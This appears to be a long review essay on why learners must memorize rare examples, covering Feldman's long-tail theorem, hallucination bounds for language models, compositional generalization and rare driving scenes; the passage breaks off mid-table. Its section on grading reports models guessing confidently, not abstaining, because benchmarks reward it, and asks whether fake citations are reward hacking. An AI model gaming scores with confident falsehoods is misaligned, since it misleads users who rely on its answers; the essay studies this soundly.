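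The best possible learner still has an error of about 15%. It has to guess on the 17% of cases it hasn't seen, and a guess among ten classes is wrong nine times in ten. In the formula $E = Uf + (1-U)s$, this learner has $U = 0.17$, $f = 0.9$ and $s = 0$, so $E = 0.17 \times 0.9 \approx 0.15$. A learner that doesn't memorize also makes errors on cases it has seen, so $s$ is positive and the total error rises to about 22%.

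### Wrong labels and photographs that never repeat

The simplest version of the theorem assumes that every label is correct. When some labels may be wrong, the penalty for each singleton is multiplied by a confidence margin, which is how much more likely the observed label is to be right than any other label. If labellers replace a fifth of the labels with random ones, the penalty is still at least 80% as large. A learner should reproduce even a singleton's wrong label, because nothing in the data shows that it is wrong. If the data contain many other examples of the same type, they reveal the mistake, and reproducing it can do harm.

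Real photographs almost never repeat exactly, so changing a model's answers on only its training photographs would not affect its accuracy on new ones. Feldman therefore assumes *coupling*, meaning that a model's answer on one example tends to carry over to other examples of the same type. A nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training example, has this property if the members of each type resemble each other. Feldman proves that some linear classifiers have it too, and argues that deep networks probably do.

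### What neural networks memorize

Researchers can't check the theorem directly because nobody knows the true frequencies of the types in a photograph collection. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested its predictions instead. Calculating every memorization score exactly would mean retraining without each example in turn, which takes millions of training runs for a set of 50,000. So they estimated the scores by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the training set, and comparing the networks that had trained on each example with those that hadn't. They used 2,000 runs for ImageNet and 4,000 each for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and MNIST (handwritten digits).

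About 32% of the ImageNet examples had memorization scores of at least 0.3. Removing them from the training set lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 points, whereas removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. The difference is modest, but the memorized examples helped more than random ones even though they included the ambiguous and mislabelled photographs. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, where the digits vary little and each has many examples.

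In a more telling test, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that each raised the networks' accuracy on a particular test image of the same class by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-100 pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which were paired with only one training image. Removing the paired training images, at most 2% of the training set, lowered CIFAR-100 accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the 888 paired test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. Each memorized image helped with one or a few similar test images and almost nothing else, as the theory predicts for examples of rare types.

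Some of the lookalikes are artifacts of the benchmark. When a training image raised accuracy on a test image by more than 40 percentage points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session, especially in CIFAR-100. More than 80% of the pairs had weaker effects, and most of these were similar but separate photographs. The benchmark probably exaggerates how much one memorized example would help on a real road, but memorized examples also helped with images that weren't duplicates.

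### Memorizing details that don't matter

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2021), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, prove that a good learner may have to store nearly everything about an example, not just its label. In one of their problems, each example is a string of $d$ bits. Strings of the same type share fixed values for some bits, while the other bits are random. A new string probably belongs to a type if it matches that type's fixed bits. A learner that has seen one string of a type can't tell which bits are fixed, so it has to keep information about every bit to recognize the next string of that type. Similarly, after one photograph of a worker holding a stop sign, a learner can't tell whether the high-visibility vest or the wet road is the important detail.

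A training set of $n$ such strings contains at most about $nd$ bits. Brown and colleagues prove that for some tasks, any learner whose error is close to the best possible must store a constant fraction of those bits, even though most of them are irrelevant to the task. The proof assumes that the types are independent of each other, which Brown and colleagues admit is a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption.

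Their result covers types with a single example. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu, 2025) covers types with more. In one of its problems, the learner has to distinguish a cluster of points in $d$ dimensions from a background. With $n$ examples of the cluster, any reasonably accurate learner must store on the order of $d/n$ bits of irrelevant detail, so doubling the number of examples halves that amount. In Brown and colleagues' bit-string problem, each additional example cuts the amount by a factor of about four. More examples of a type reduce the need to memorize it, but as a long-tailed dataset grows, new types with only one example keep appearing.

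### The cost to small groups

*Differential privacy* deliberately limits memorization by restricting how much any one training example can change the model, so that outsiders can't tell from the model whether a particular person's record was in the data. Compression shrinks a model to reduce the resources it needs, which can leave less room for exceptions. Feldman cites results in which training with differential privacy lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. His theorem implies that better methods can close only part of such gaps if the data are long-tailed.

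Limiting memorization reduces accuracy more for smaller groups. Feldman considers a learner that can't raise any example's memorization score above 0.5 and a population of two groups. Each group has its own 5,000 types and ten classes, with frequencies that follow Zipf's law. The limit lowers accuracy by about 1.5 points for the group with 50,000 training examples and about 3.5 points for the group with 10,000. A group with 50,000 examples but 25,000 types would lose about 3.1 points, so a more varied group loses more accuracy even if it isn't smaller. Other researchers have measured similarly uneven losses in private training and compression.

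*Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of the usual private training method, which caps each example's effect on an update and then adds random noise. Both steps suppress memorization, and according to the analysis, the resulting loss of accuracy is particularly severe on long-tailed data. Brown and colleagues point out that a successful learner has to memorize unique members of small groups, with all their peculiar details, and that these records are the most likely to be sensitive.

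Feldman suggests looser limits for the groups that suffer most, if the gain in accuracy justifies the added risk. A car's compressed vision system could keep its average accuracy but become less accurate on rare cases, and a test on ordinary driving would barely show the change.

### Where the assumptions can fail

The theorem's most important assumption is that a learner can't work out the label of a type it hasn't seen. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, study a case where it can. In their linear model, each example combines a few features, many of them rare, and the correct answer is a weighted sum of the features. They prove that a learner that memorizes its training data can often recover the weight of a feature it has seen only once. It can then answer accurately for combinations of such features that never occurred in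 training.

Neural networks behaved similarly in experiments. In one, the task was to add three handwritten digits, with 9 the rarest. Networks that processed each digit separately and then combined the results did well on combinations they had never seen, while a network that took in all three images at once did much worse. Another test included handwritten characters that each appeared exactly once in training. Networks did well on new pairs of these characters only if they had memorized the training data and could combine what they had memorized.

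If the world works like this, memorizing rare parts lowers the failure rate on unseen wholes, and the number of unseen combinations overstates the danger. But sums are an easy case, because each part contributes the same amount whatever surrounds it. In Koopman's stop-sign example, the same sign on the same post means something different when a worker is holding it.

Another assumption is coupling, meaning that a network that fits an example also learns its type. Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues show in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (2024) that this can fail. One dataset they use, Waterbirds, contains photographs in which most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. A network can learn to rely on the background and memorize the few water birds on land. Its training error then falls to zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what the birds look like, and it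 is likely to fail on the next water bird on land. A training method that discourages this kind of memorization did better on the minority groups. These results show that fitting rare examples isn't sufficient, which is consistent with Feldman's theorem, since the theorem shows only that it is necessary.

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (*A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, 2021) also questioned whether useful and useless examples look alike. They built versions of CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CIFAR-100 in which 20% of the examples were atypical and another 20% had random labels. In ordinary training, the network's confidence didn't distinguish the two groups. When the researchers gave the network flipped and cropped copies of the images it was least sure about, its confidence rose on the atypical examples and stayed low on the mislabelled ones. This weakens the case for reproducing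 wrong labels, but it doesn't help with the 684 singletons, which all have correct labels and differ only in how often their types will come back.

In *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) criticize theories of memorization for lumping atypical examples together with noise. They want learners to memorize atypical examples for fairness and suppress noise for privacy and robustness. This requires a reliable way to tell the two apart, and D'souza and colleagues' method is only a start. On CIFAR-100, giving the copies only to the images the network was least sure about produced lower accuracy than giving them to every image.

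Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025) conclude in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization* that memorization is not necessary for good generalization, the most direct challenge to Feldman's result in recent theory. They show that for any learner, compressing its model gives another learner that doesn't memorize its training data and has a comparable generalization error. But they define generalization error as the gap between a model's error on new data and its error on training data, and a useless model that ignores its training data and guesses has no gap. Feldman measures how far a learner falls short of the best possible one, so both results can be true.

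They also study a narrower setting, a family of problems called stochastic convex optimization, and define memorization differently. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (2026) reviews this dispute and concludes that whether a learner has to memorize depends heavily on the definition of memorization and how the learner represents its model.

### The best possible error also falls

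Feldman's theorem compares a learner with the best possible learner given the same number of examples. The best possible error falls as the training set grows, so the theorem doesn't prove that errors will always stay above a fixed level. In Feldman's example with 5,000 types and ten classes, the best possible error falls from 11.3% with 10,000 examples to 1.8% with 50,000.

The formulas give the same pattern for the 50,000-type example. The last column is the cost of guessing on singletons while fitting everything else.

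| Training examples | Best possible error | Extra error from guessing on singletons |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 15% | 7.2 points |
| 500,000 | 2.1% | 3.3 points |
| 5 million | 0.00013% | 0.0012 points |

As the number of examples grows, refusing to memorize adds less error in absolute terms but more relative to the best possible error. It more than doubles the error at 500,000 examples and multiplies it by about ten at 5 million. With infinitely many types, the best possible error would fall only as fast as the unseen share, which can shrink extremely slowly.

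If a model is too simple to represent the exceptions, its error may never fall below a certain level, however much data it receives. *Long-Tail Theory Under Gaussian Mixtures* (Bolatov, Tezekbayev and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with film reviews. Most negative reviews contain mostly negative phrases, but a few contain a lot of praise before calling the film a failure. In the paper's simplified version, a linear classifier, which separates the classes with one straight boundary, can't get its error much below half the share of negative reviews that are atypical. If that share is 10%, the minimum error is about 5%. A classifier that can give the atypical reviews their own cluster can get its error arbitrarily close to zero if the clusters are far enough apart.

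Bolatov and colleagues also note that Feldman's theorem gives no upper limit on error, so it doesn't guarantee that any practical learner will approach the best possible one. The theorem also doesn't support premise 3, the claim that systems tend to fail on unseen types. The best learner in the Zipf example fails on 90% of unseen types because Feldman assumed that their labels are unpredictable. If a real system could infer the right response to half of the unseen types and guessed on the rest, the 15% would fall to less than 8% with no additional examples.

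## Rare facts that language models cannot work out

The best learner in Feldman's Zipf example fails on unseen types because nothing in its data predicts their labels. The same is true of some real questions, such as the birthday of an obscure stranger. Other people's birthdays don't help predict it, so a model that has never come across the date can only guess, and 364 of the 365 possible guesses are wrong. An answer is *arbitrary* if a system can know it only by having seen it, and *derivable* if the system could infer it from other things it has learned. Whether 572 is smaller than 120,523 is derivable, because the rule for comparing numbers also covers pairs that never appeared in training. Driving involves both kinds of answer. A car might infer that floodwater is dangerous, but an unfamiliar road sign may have a meaning that nobody could guess from its shape.

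Premise 3, that systems tend to fail on types they have not encountered, is strongest when the answer is arbitrary. The best-studied examples come from language models, which often produce a confident, plausible falsehood when they lack a fact. Researchers call this a *hallucination*.

### Why a good predictor invents birthdays

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved a lower limit on how often *calibrated* *base models* hallucinate. A base model has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large collection of text. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, if a calibrated model produces each of a group of statements with probability $z$, those statements have an average frequency of $z$ in real text. Pretraining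 pushes a model toward calibration, because a model whose probabilities are consistently too high or too low could predict the text better by rescaling them.

Suppose a model is trained only on true birthday notices, and 20% of future notices will be about people missing from the training text. A calibrated model gives such notices about 20% of its probability. Even if it knows these people's names, it can't work out their birthdays, so it spreads the 20% evenly over all 365 dates, and 364/365 of that goes to false notices. About 19.9% of the notices it writes will therefore be false, even though it was never trained on a false one.

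Since the Good-Turing method estimates the unseen share from singletons, Kalai and Vempala can state the limit in terms of the training text. With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \frac{\text{facts seen exactly once}}{n} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\frac{\text{facts}}{\text{possible falsehoods}} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of training documents, each with at most one fact. The third term is tiny if false alternatives vastly outnumber the facts, as in their example of a sentence about what someone ate for lunch, where, when and why. For birthdays, with 364 false dates for each true one, it comes to 0.82, and the formula guarantees nothing. Kalai and Vempala repaired this two years later, with two colleagues.

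The result does not apply to facts a model can derive by learning a rule, such as arithmetic. It also does not apply to facts that the training text repeats, since these aren't singletons. Kalai and Vempala put references to books and articles in this second group, because authors and indexes list nearly every publication several times. Yet invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations, and lawyers who filed invented court cases had to pay a $5,000 fine. Kalai and Vempala suspect that limited model capacity may be to blame. In the formula $E = Uf + (1-U)s$, such errors count toward $s$, the failure rate on what the system has already seen.

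If the source of the text stays the same, the limit and the unseen share both fall as the text grows. Kalai and Vempala remark that under power laws a constant fraction of entities often appears exactly once, however large the dataset, but this is a fraction of the *distinct* facts, not of the $n$ documents.

In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. A slope of only one half is compatible with the theorem because miscalibration also rose. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, halved hallucination in some cases but worsened calibration.

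Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that a model can't avoid hallucinating just by giving up calibration if it still makes statements that are missing from its training data. They keep Kalai and Vempala's assumption that, given the training data, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. If the world contains at most $K$ facts and there are $M$ unseen statements, each has at most a $K/M$ chance of being true, so when $M$ is far larger than $K$, nearly everything new that the model produces is false. More data doesn't change this, although it can reduce how often the model has to produce something new.

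The assumption fits birthdays but rules out inference. A model that has read that Anna is older than Ben and Ben is older than Cara can correctly write that Anna is older than Cara, even if it has never read that. Under the assumption, this new sentence would be no more likely to be true than its opposite.

### From writing statements to judging them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect writing true statements to the simpler task of recognizing them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are true ones from the same source as the training text and the other half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model's probability of writing it exceeds $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues prove that

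$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta.$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is false, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration.

The proof handles the two possible mistakes separately. Each falsehood that the model wrongly accepts makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above the threshold of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, at least twice as much. True statements that the model wrongly rejects all have probabilities below the threshold, so together they receive at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of the model's output. A calibrated model gives everything below the threshold as much total probability as real text does, so any of that probability not given to true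 statements must go to falsehoods.

In the birthday example, notices about people missing from the training data are a fifth of the true statements and therefore a tenth of the test. The model can't tell these notices from false ones, so its best policy is to reject every unfamiliar notice, which gets that tenth wrong. Doubling this 10% error rate gives 20%, as before.

The same formula covers errors on questions whose answers can be worked out. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, because language models process text in chunks rather than letters. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spells the word out and gets the correct answer, 1. Other answers can be worked out in principle but take too much computation, such as the contents of a well-encrypted message.

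For arbitrary facts, Kalai and colleagues replace the 300 in the earlier formula with 2 and extend it to cover questions and "I don't know" answers. If the singleton share of birthdays is 20% and there are a billion training examples, a calibrated base model must give false dates at least about 19% of the time. They also construct a calibrated model that gives false dates just under 20% of the time, so the lower limit is nearly exact.

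Their summary, that 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, is imprecise. The theorem, like the Good-Turing estimate, divides the number of facts that appear once by the number of training examples, not by the number of distinct facts. It also assumes that users ask about people in proportion to how often the training text mentions them. If users ask about obscure people more often than that, the error rate will be higher.

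### Whether a model has to guess

The "must" in Kalai and Vempala's title applies only to models that are calibrated in their theorem's sense, and they warn readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a program that answers from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know", never hallucinates. Such a program isn't calibrated in that sense, and a finished product doesn't have to be. Developers adjust base models in a second stage, *post-training*, partly to reduce hallucination. In a talk of the same title, Vempala said that post-training could in principle reduce it to zero.

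Abstaining removes the error without supplying the answer. A model that admits it doesn't know a birthday is more trustworthy than one that invents a date, but the share of questions it can't answer is as large as before. (In a moving car, declining to act can itself be dangerous.)

Post-trained models still guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They blame the way developers grade models. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit, so a model that guesses when unsure will outscore an otherwise identical one that abstains. They propose stating a penalty for wrong answers in the question. If a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, a right one earns 1 and abstaining earns 0, answering raises the expected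 score only when the chance of being right is above $t$. At $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 3 points.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models of the time with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They also tested a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. The table gives results without a stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores, and the models left the remaining questions unanswered.

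| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 and about a seventh of the right ones. It lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty. It also improved every score with no penalty when the researchers used it to pick the better of the two answers.

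This shows that the scoring rule can reverse whether a safeguard appears to help or hurt, but it is weaker evidence that grading causes the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) objects that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and rewards for guessing as causes but don't separate the two empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The stated penalties also changed behaviour less than they should have. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

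Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, doubt that better incentives would be enough, because models may be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Even a perfectly calibrated model can lack this ability. If it gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, its confidence doesn't help determine which answers to withhold.

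One measure of how well a model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. Yona and colleagues find that published values for factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a model with a value of 0.71 that is wrong on 25% of questions. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. At 0.85 it still had to withhold about 28%, and this share fell below 5% only at 0.95 or higher.

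Yona and colleagues prefer that models give uncertain answers with an honest hedge, and they define hallucination as *confident* error. A hedged guess at a birthday does less harm than a confident one, but it is still wrong 364 times in 365. They accept that a confidently mistaken model can improve only by acquiring more knowledge.

### What current models can recall

Leading models have improved quickly on tests of obscure facts. *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, has questions on law, health, business and other fields. Its score, from −100 to 100, subtracts wrong answers from right ones. When Artificial Analysis (2025) published the first results in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as right ones. A year later, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, although the new version, v1.1,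 omits questions that had become too easy.

The leading models differ in how often they answer wrongly instead of leaving a question unanswered. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, which together imply that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and leaves about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply about 59% right, under 5% wrong and about 37% unanswered or partly answered. Carbon would suit a reader who most wants to avoid false answers, though it gives fewer correct ones.

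The older explanation for these failures was that models hadn't stored the facts. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the pretraining documents that mentioned both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that accuracy depended on the count. They estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

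Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found that storage is no longer the main obstacle, at least for facts in Wikipedia. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. To count as knowing the fact, the model also had to answer four questions about it, worded differently and asked in both directions, such as where a band first played and which band first played there.

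GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall between a quarter and a third of them without reasoning. Reasoning before answering cut that to 11% or 12%. Recall failed more often on rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth, but without reasoning it recalled only 63% of the rare facts it had stored and 85% of the popular ones. Reasoning narrowed this gap in recall from 21 points to 12.5.

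A recall failure is an error on a fact that appeared in the model's training data, so it belongs to $s$, and better training or more reasoning can reduce it. Neither can produce an arbitrary fact that was never in the data. In models designed to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models couldn't recall directly, but at most a fifth of the facts they hadn't stored. Calderon and colleagues caution that Wikipedia covers relatively prominent facts. A birthday mentioned in a single obituary is a harder case. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report that failures on rare, specialized, cultural and time-dependent knowledge have persisted even as larger models have improved on average.

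### Looking the answer up

A model that can search doesn't need to memorize a person's birthday. Kandpal and colleagues found that models depended less on their training data when given retrieved documents, and Kalai and Vempala recommend consulting a database of facts even if it contains nothing beyond the training text.

When a model can look up a fact, it can derive an answer that it could not otherwise work out. If it has an obituary in its input, for example, it only has to read the date, and it can check its reply against the text. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical reason for hallucination in that situation, although models do sometimes add invented details when summarizing a document. How often a fact appears also matters much less, because a date in one obituary is as useful as a date on a thousand pages if the search finds it. The unseen share of facts is then the share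 missing from every source the model can reach, which may be far smaller than the share missing from its memory.

Search will still miss some facts, such as birthdays that nobody has published, and a model graded on accuracy alone gains by guessing when its search fails. Yona and colleagues add that a model needs to gauge its own uncertainty to decide when to search and whether to trust the result over its memory. They say current search agents lack this ability and search more than they need to.

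A car could look up arbitrary facts about driving, such as the meaning of a foreign road sign, if it detected that the sign was unfamiliar. But it has to infer what a worker holding a stop sign is about to do, because no database records that.

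## Whether skill on common cases carries over to unseen ones

A car that meets a worker holding a stop sign for the first time may already have learned everything it needs, including that road workers direct traffic and that a person can turn a sign they are holding. In a derivable case like this one, premise 3 amounts to the claim that the car will fail to combine what it has learned. Supporters of this claim usually cite the number of possible combinations, while skeptics point out that one rule can cover a great many of them.

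### Twenty features, a million scenes

Wentworth's case against fixing failures one at a time rests on a broader claim in *What's Hard About Long Tails?* that the world can vary in many ways. If each of these is a dimension, road scenes fill a high-dimensional space with "exponentially many corners", each an unusual combination of circumstances.

Suppose we describe every road scene by 20 yes-or-no features, such as night, rain, traffic cones, a cyclist or a dog, which allows $2^{20}$, or about a million, different scenes. Suppose each feature is present in one encounter in ten, independently of the others, so that none of them is rare. After 10,000 encounters, a car has met each feature about 1,000 times but only about 2,400 of the million scenes, and about 15% of its next encounters will be with combinations it hasn't met before. After a million encounters, the figure is still 1.3%. Common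 features can therefore combine to produce a long tail of rare scenes.

Wentworth's conclusion depends on his claim that patching one problem "won't fix the others". That is true only if different combinations of features need different responses, or if the system has to learn the same response separately for each combination. Whether this is the case depends on how many features jointly decide what the car should do, not on the combinations alone.

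| Features that jointly decide the response | Number of such groups | Times the car meets each group in 10,000 encounters | In 1 million encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 190 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 1,140 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 38,760 | 0.01 | 1 |

If each feature of a scene affects the right response independently of the others (slow down for rain, leave room for a cyclist), the car needs 20 rules and gets plenty of practice with all of them. If the right response to the same scenes depends on groups of six features, as when six of Wentworth's subsystems interact, about 37% of the groups will still not have come up after a million encounters.

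Real driving contains some interactions, in which two or three features together determine the right response. Koopman gives examples involving stop signs and school children. A car must stay stopped when a crossing guard extends a stop paddle, but can ignore the paddle when it hangs loosely at the guard's side. A stop sign on a school bus counts when it is extended but not when it is folded back. A student may even wear a T-shirt with a large stop sign printed on it. These examples show that the first row of the table is too optimistic for driving, but they fall far short of establishing the last row.

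### One rule for many scenes

A commenter on Wentworth's essay observed that human drivers have backup rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the driver can't identify the thing. Koopman, who is pessimistic about machines, describes people doing something similar in unfamiliar situations. They notice that something feels wrong and reduce their risk while they work out what to do. The same response, slowing down to think, works in many different situations, although it works badly if the danger is coming from behind.

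Another commenter argued that an AI system that generalizes well would also handle the long tail well, or would at least learn along the way. But the commenter added that a system's abilities might generalize well while its grasp of what people want it to do generalizes badly. Wentworth thought this was roughly the right objection. Better prediction doesn't help if the system's instructions misdescribe what people want in unusual cases.

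Mathematics offers good evidence that machines can solve unseen problems. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The proof, which OpenAI published with *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), also settles two other central conjectures of analysis. Nobody had a proof before, so the models can't have memorized one. Premise 3 is therefore false if it means that systems always fail on unseen cases.

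The proof is much weaker evidence about how *often* systems fail. A proof can be derived entirely from accepted axioms. A model also needs only one correct attempt out of many, because a proof checker can reject the bad ones. A self-driving car has to get an unfamiliar scene right the first time, often within a second or two, and nothing checks its plan as rigorously as a proof checker would.

### New objects and new combinations

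In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied how image models handle concepts that are rare in their training data. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, mostly kinds of object, appeared in five collections of captioned images, the largest of which had 400 million. They compared these counts with the performance of 34 models. Ten were versions of CLIP, which learns to match images with captions, and the rest generated images from text.

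Each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raised performance by roughly the same amount, so steady improvement took exponentially more data. More than two-thirds of the concepts were almost absent from the collections. The researchers built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird. The 40 CLIP models they tested scored up to 20 points lower on it than on ImageNet, although the gap was smaller for larger models.

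These results fit premise 3, but they largely concern arbitrary knowledge. The classification tests asked models to pick an object's name. Nobody could work out the name "tropical kingbird" from looking at the bird, and a self-driving car wouldn't need it to respond to one on the road.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), including three of the same researchers, studied the second kind of novelty, familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. For *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, they searched CLIP models' training data to identify photographs whose objects had all appeared in it, but never together. When finding the right photograph for a caption, the models did nearly as well on these new combinations as on known ones. The gap was slightly larger when they had to find the right caption for a photograph. How often each object had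 appeared in training predicted success on the combination, and the rarest object limited performance.

This resembles the first row of the table, where the car learns one feature at a time and combinations add almost no difficulty. But a model can do well on this task by detecting the objects, however they are related. A search for a person and a stop sign would find both of Koopman's stop-sign scenes, the one with the worker and the one with the pedestrian. Wiedemer and colleagues expect more complex combinations to be harder to predict, such as those that require matching each attribute to the right object.

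Other experiments show that the variety of the training combinations matters more than the amount of data. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) trained a standard image network to report two properties of a picture, such as a digit and its colour. In one experiment, each property had three values, and each value appeared in only one training combination. The network's accuracy fell by 60% to 80% on the combinations it hadn't seen, and a large gap remained even with four times as much data of the same kind. If every 7 is red and nothing else is, the network can identify a 7 by its colour without learning its shape, just as a network can identify water birds by the background if they always appear on water.

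The network did much better when trained on more of the possible combinations. Once it had seen more than about 75% of them, its accuracy on the rest exceeded 90% on most of the datasets. Uselis and colleagues also prove that far fewer can be enough in the ideal case where a network represents each picture as the sum of one part for colour and one for shape. Two combinations for each colour and each shape are then enough to learn a classifier that gets all the others right. CLIP and DINO, another large image model, came close to this for some properties and fell well short for others.

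For a car company, this means that ten million more miles of the usual driving may teach the car little about new combinations, while fewer, deliberately varied miles could teach it a lot. But with 20 features, requiring the car to see 75% of the combinations would be hopeless, because that would be nearly 800,000 scenes.

Larger networks may need to train on a much smaller share of the possible combinations. In *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025) built artificial tasks by combining a few modules from a larger set, then trained networks on some combinations and tested them on others. With 16 modules and up to three per task, large enough networks predicted the answers to the held-out tasks almost perfectly. The number of training tasks the networks needed grew much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. Redhardt and colleagues also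 prove that the number of neurons a network needs grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas the number needed to memorize every combination grows exponentially.

However, the network couldn't use a module that was missing from its training tasks, and it had trouble when some modules appeared there only with one another. More importantly, the study's definition of a task family excludes cases in which the effect of a combination depends purely on context, with no structure shared between combinations. The result therefore supports the optimists where such structure exists, but they and Wentworth disagree about whether it does.

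### Driving models in rare scenes

How low $f$, the failure rate on unseen types, must be depends on how much of driving is rare. *WOD-E2E* gives one estimate, based on driving logs covering 6.4 million miles. Waymo's software picked out 6,888 of those miles, or 0.1%, as rare and difficult, and human reviewers kept about 30% of them, or roughly 0.03% of the total. If the same share applied to encounters and a car handled everything else perfectly, it would have to handle nine in ten of the rare scenes to reach the 99.997% that Russell Ong of iMerit cited. This is only a rough guide, because the software searched mainly for kinds of difficulty that Waymo already knew about.

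*WOD-E2E* also tests models on 4,021 clips of such scenes. It compares a model's planned path with three paths that trained raters have scored from 0 to 10, rather than checking whether the model copies what the driver did. Waymo treats a score of 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path. Training a simple baseline model on the rare clips raised its average score on a similar test only from 7.14 to 7.22. Giving it more cameras and letting it generate several plans raised the score to 7.39, and the best of the outside entries that Waymo describes scored 7.99 on the public test. Even a model that averages 8 could produce a substantial number of unacceptable plans. The test also has no matching set of ordinary scenes, so we can't use it to measure how much of a model's difficulty comes from rarity.

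*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) compares driving models on familiar and unseen cases, using 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a driving simulator. One route in each pair contains a kind of scenario that standard training includes. The other has the same road and traffic but one important change, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The table shows the share of routes that the four strongest learned models failed, calculated from the published success rates.

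| Model | Fails on familiar scenario | Fails on changed scenario |
|---|---|---|
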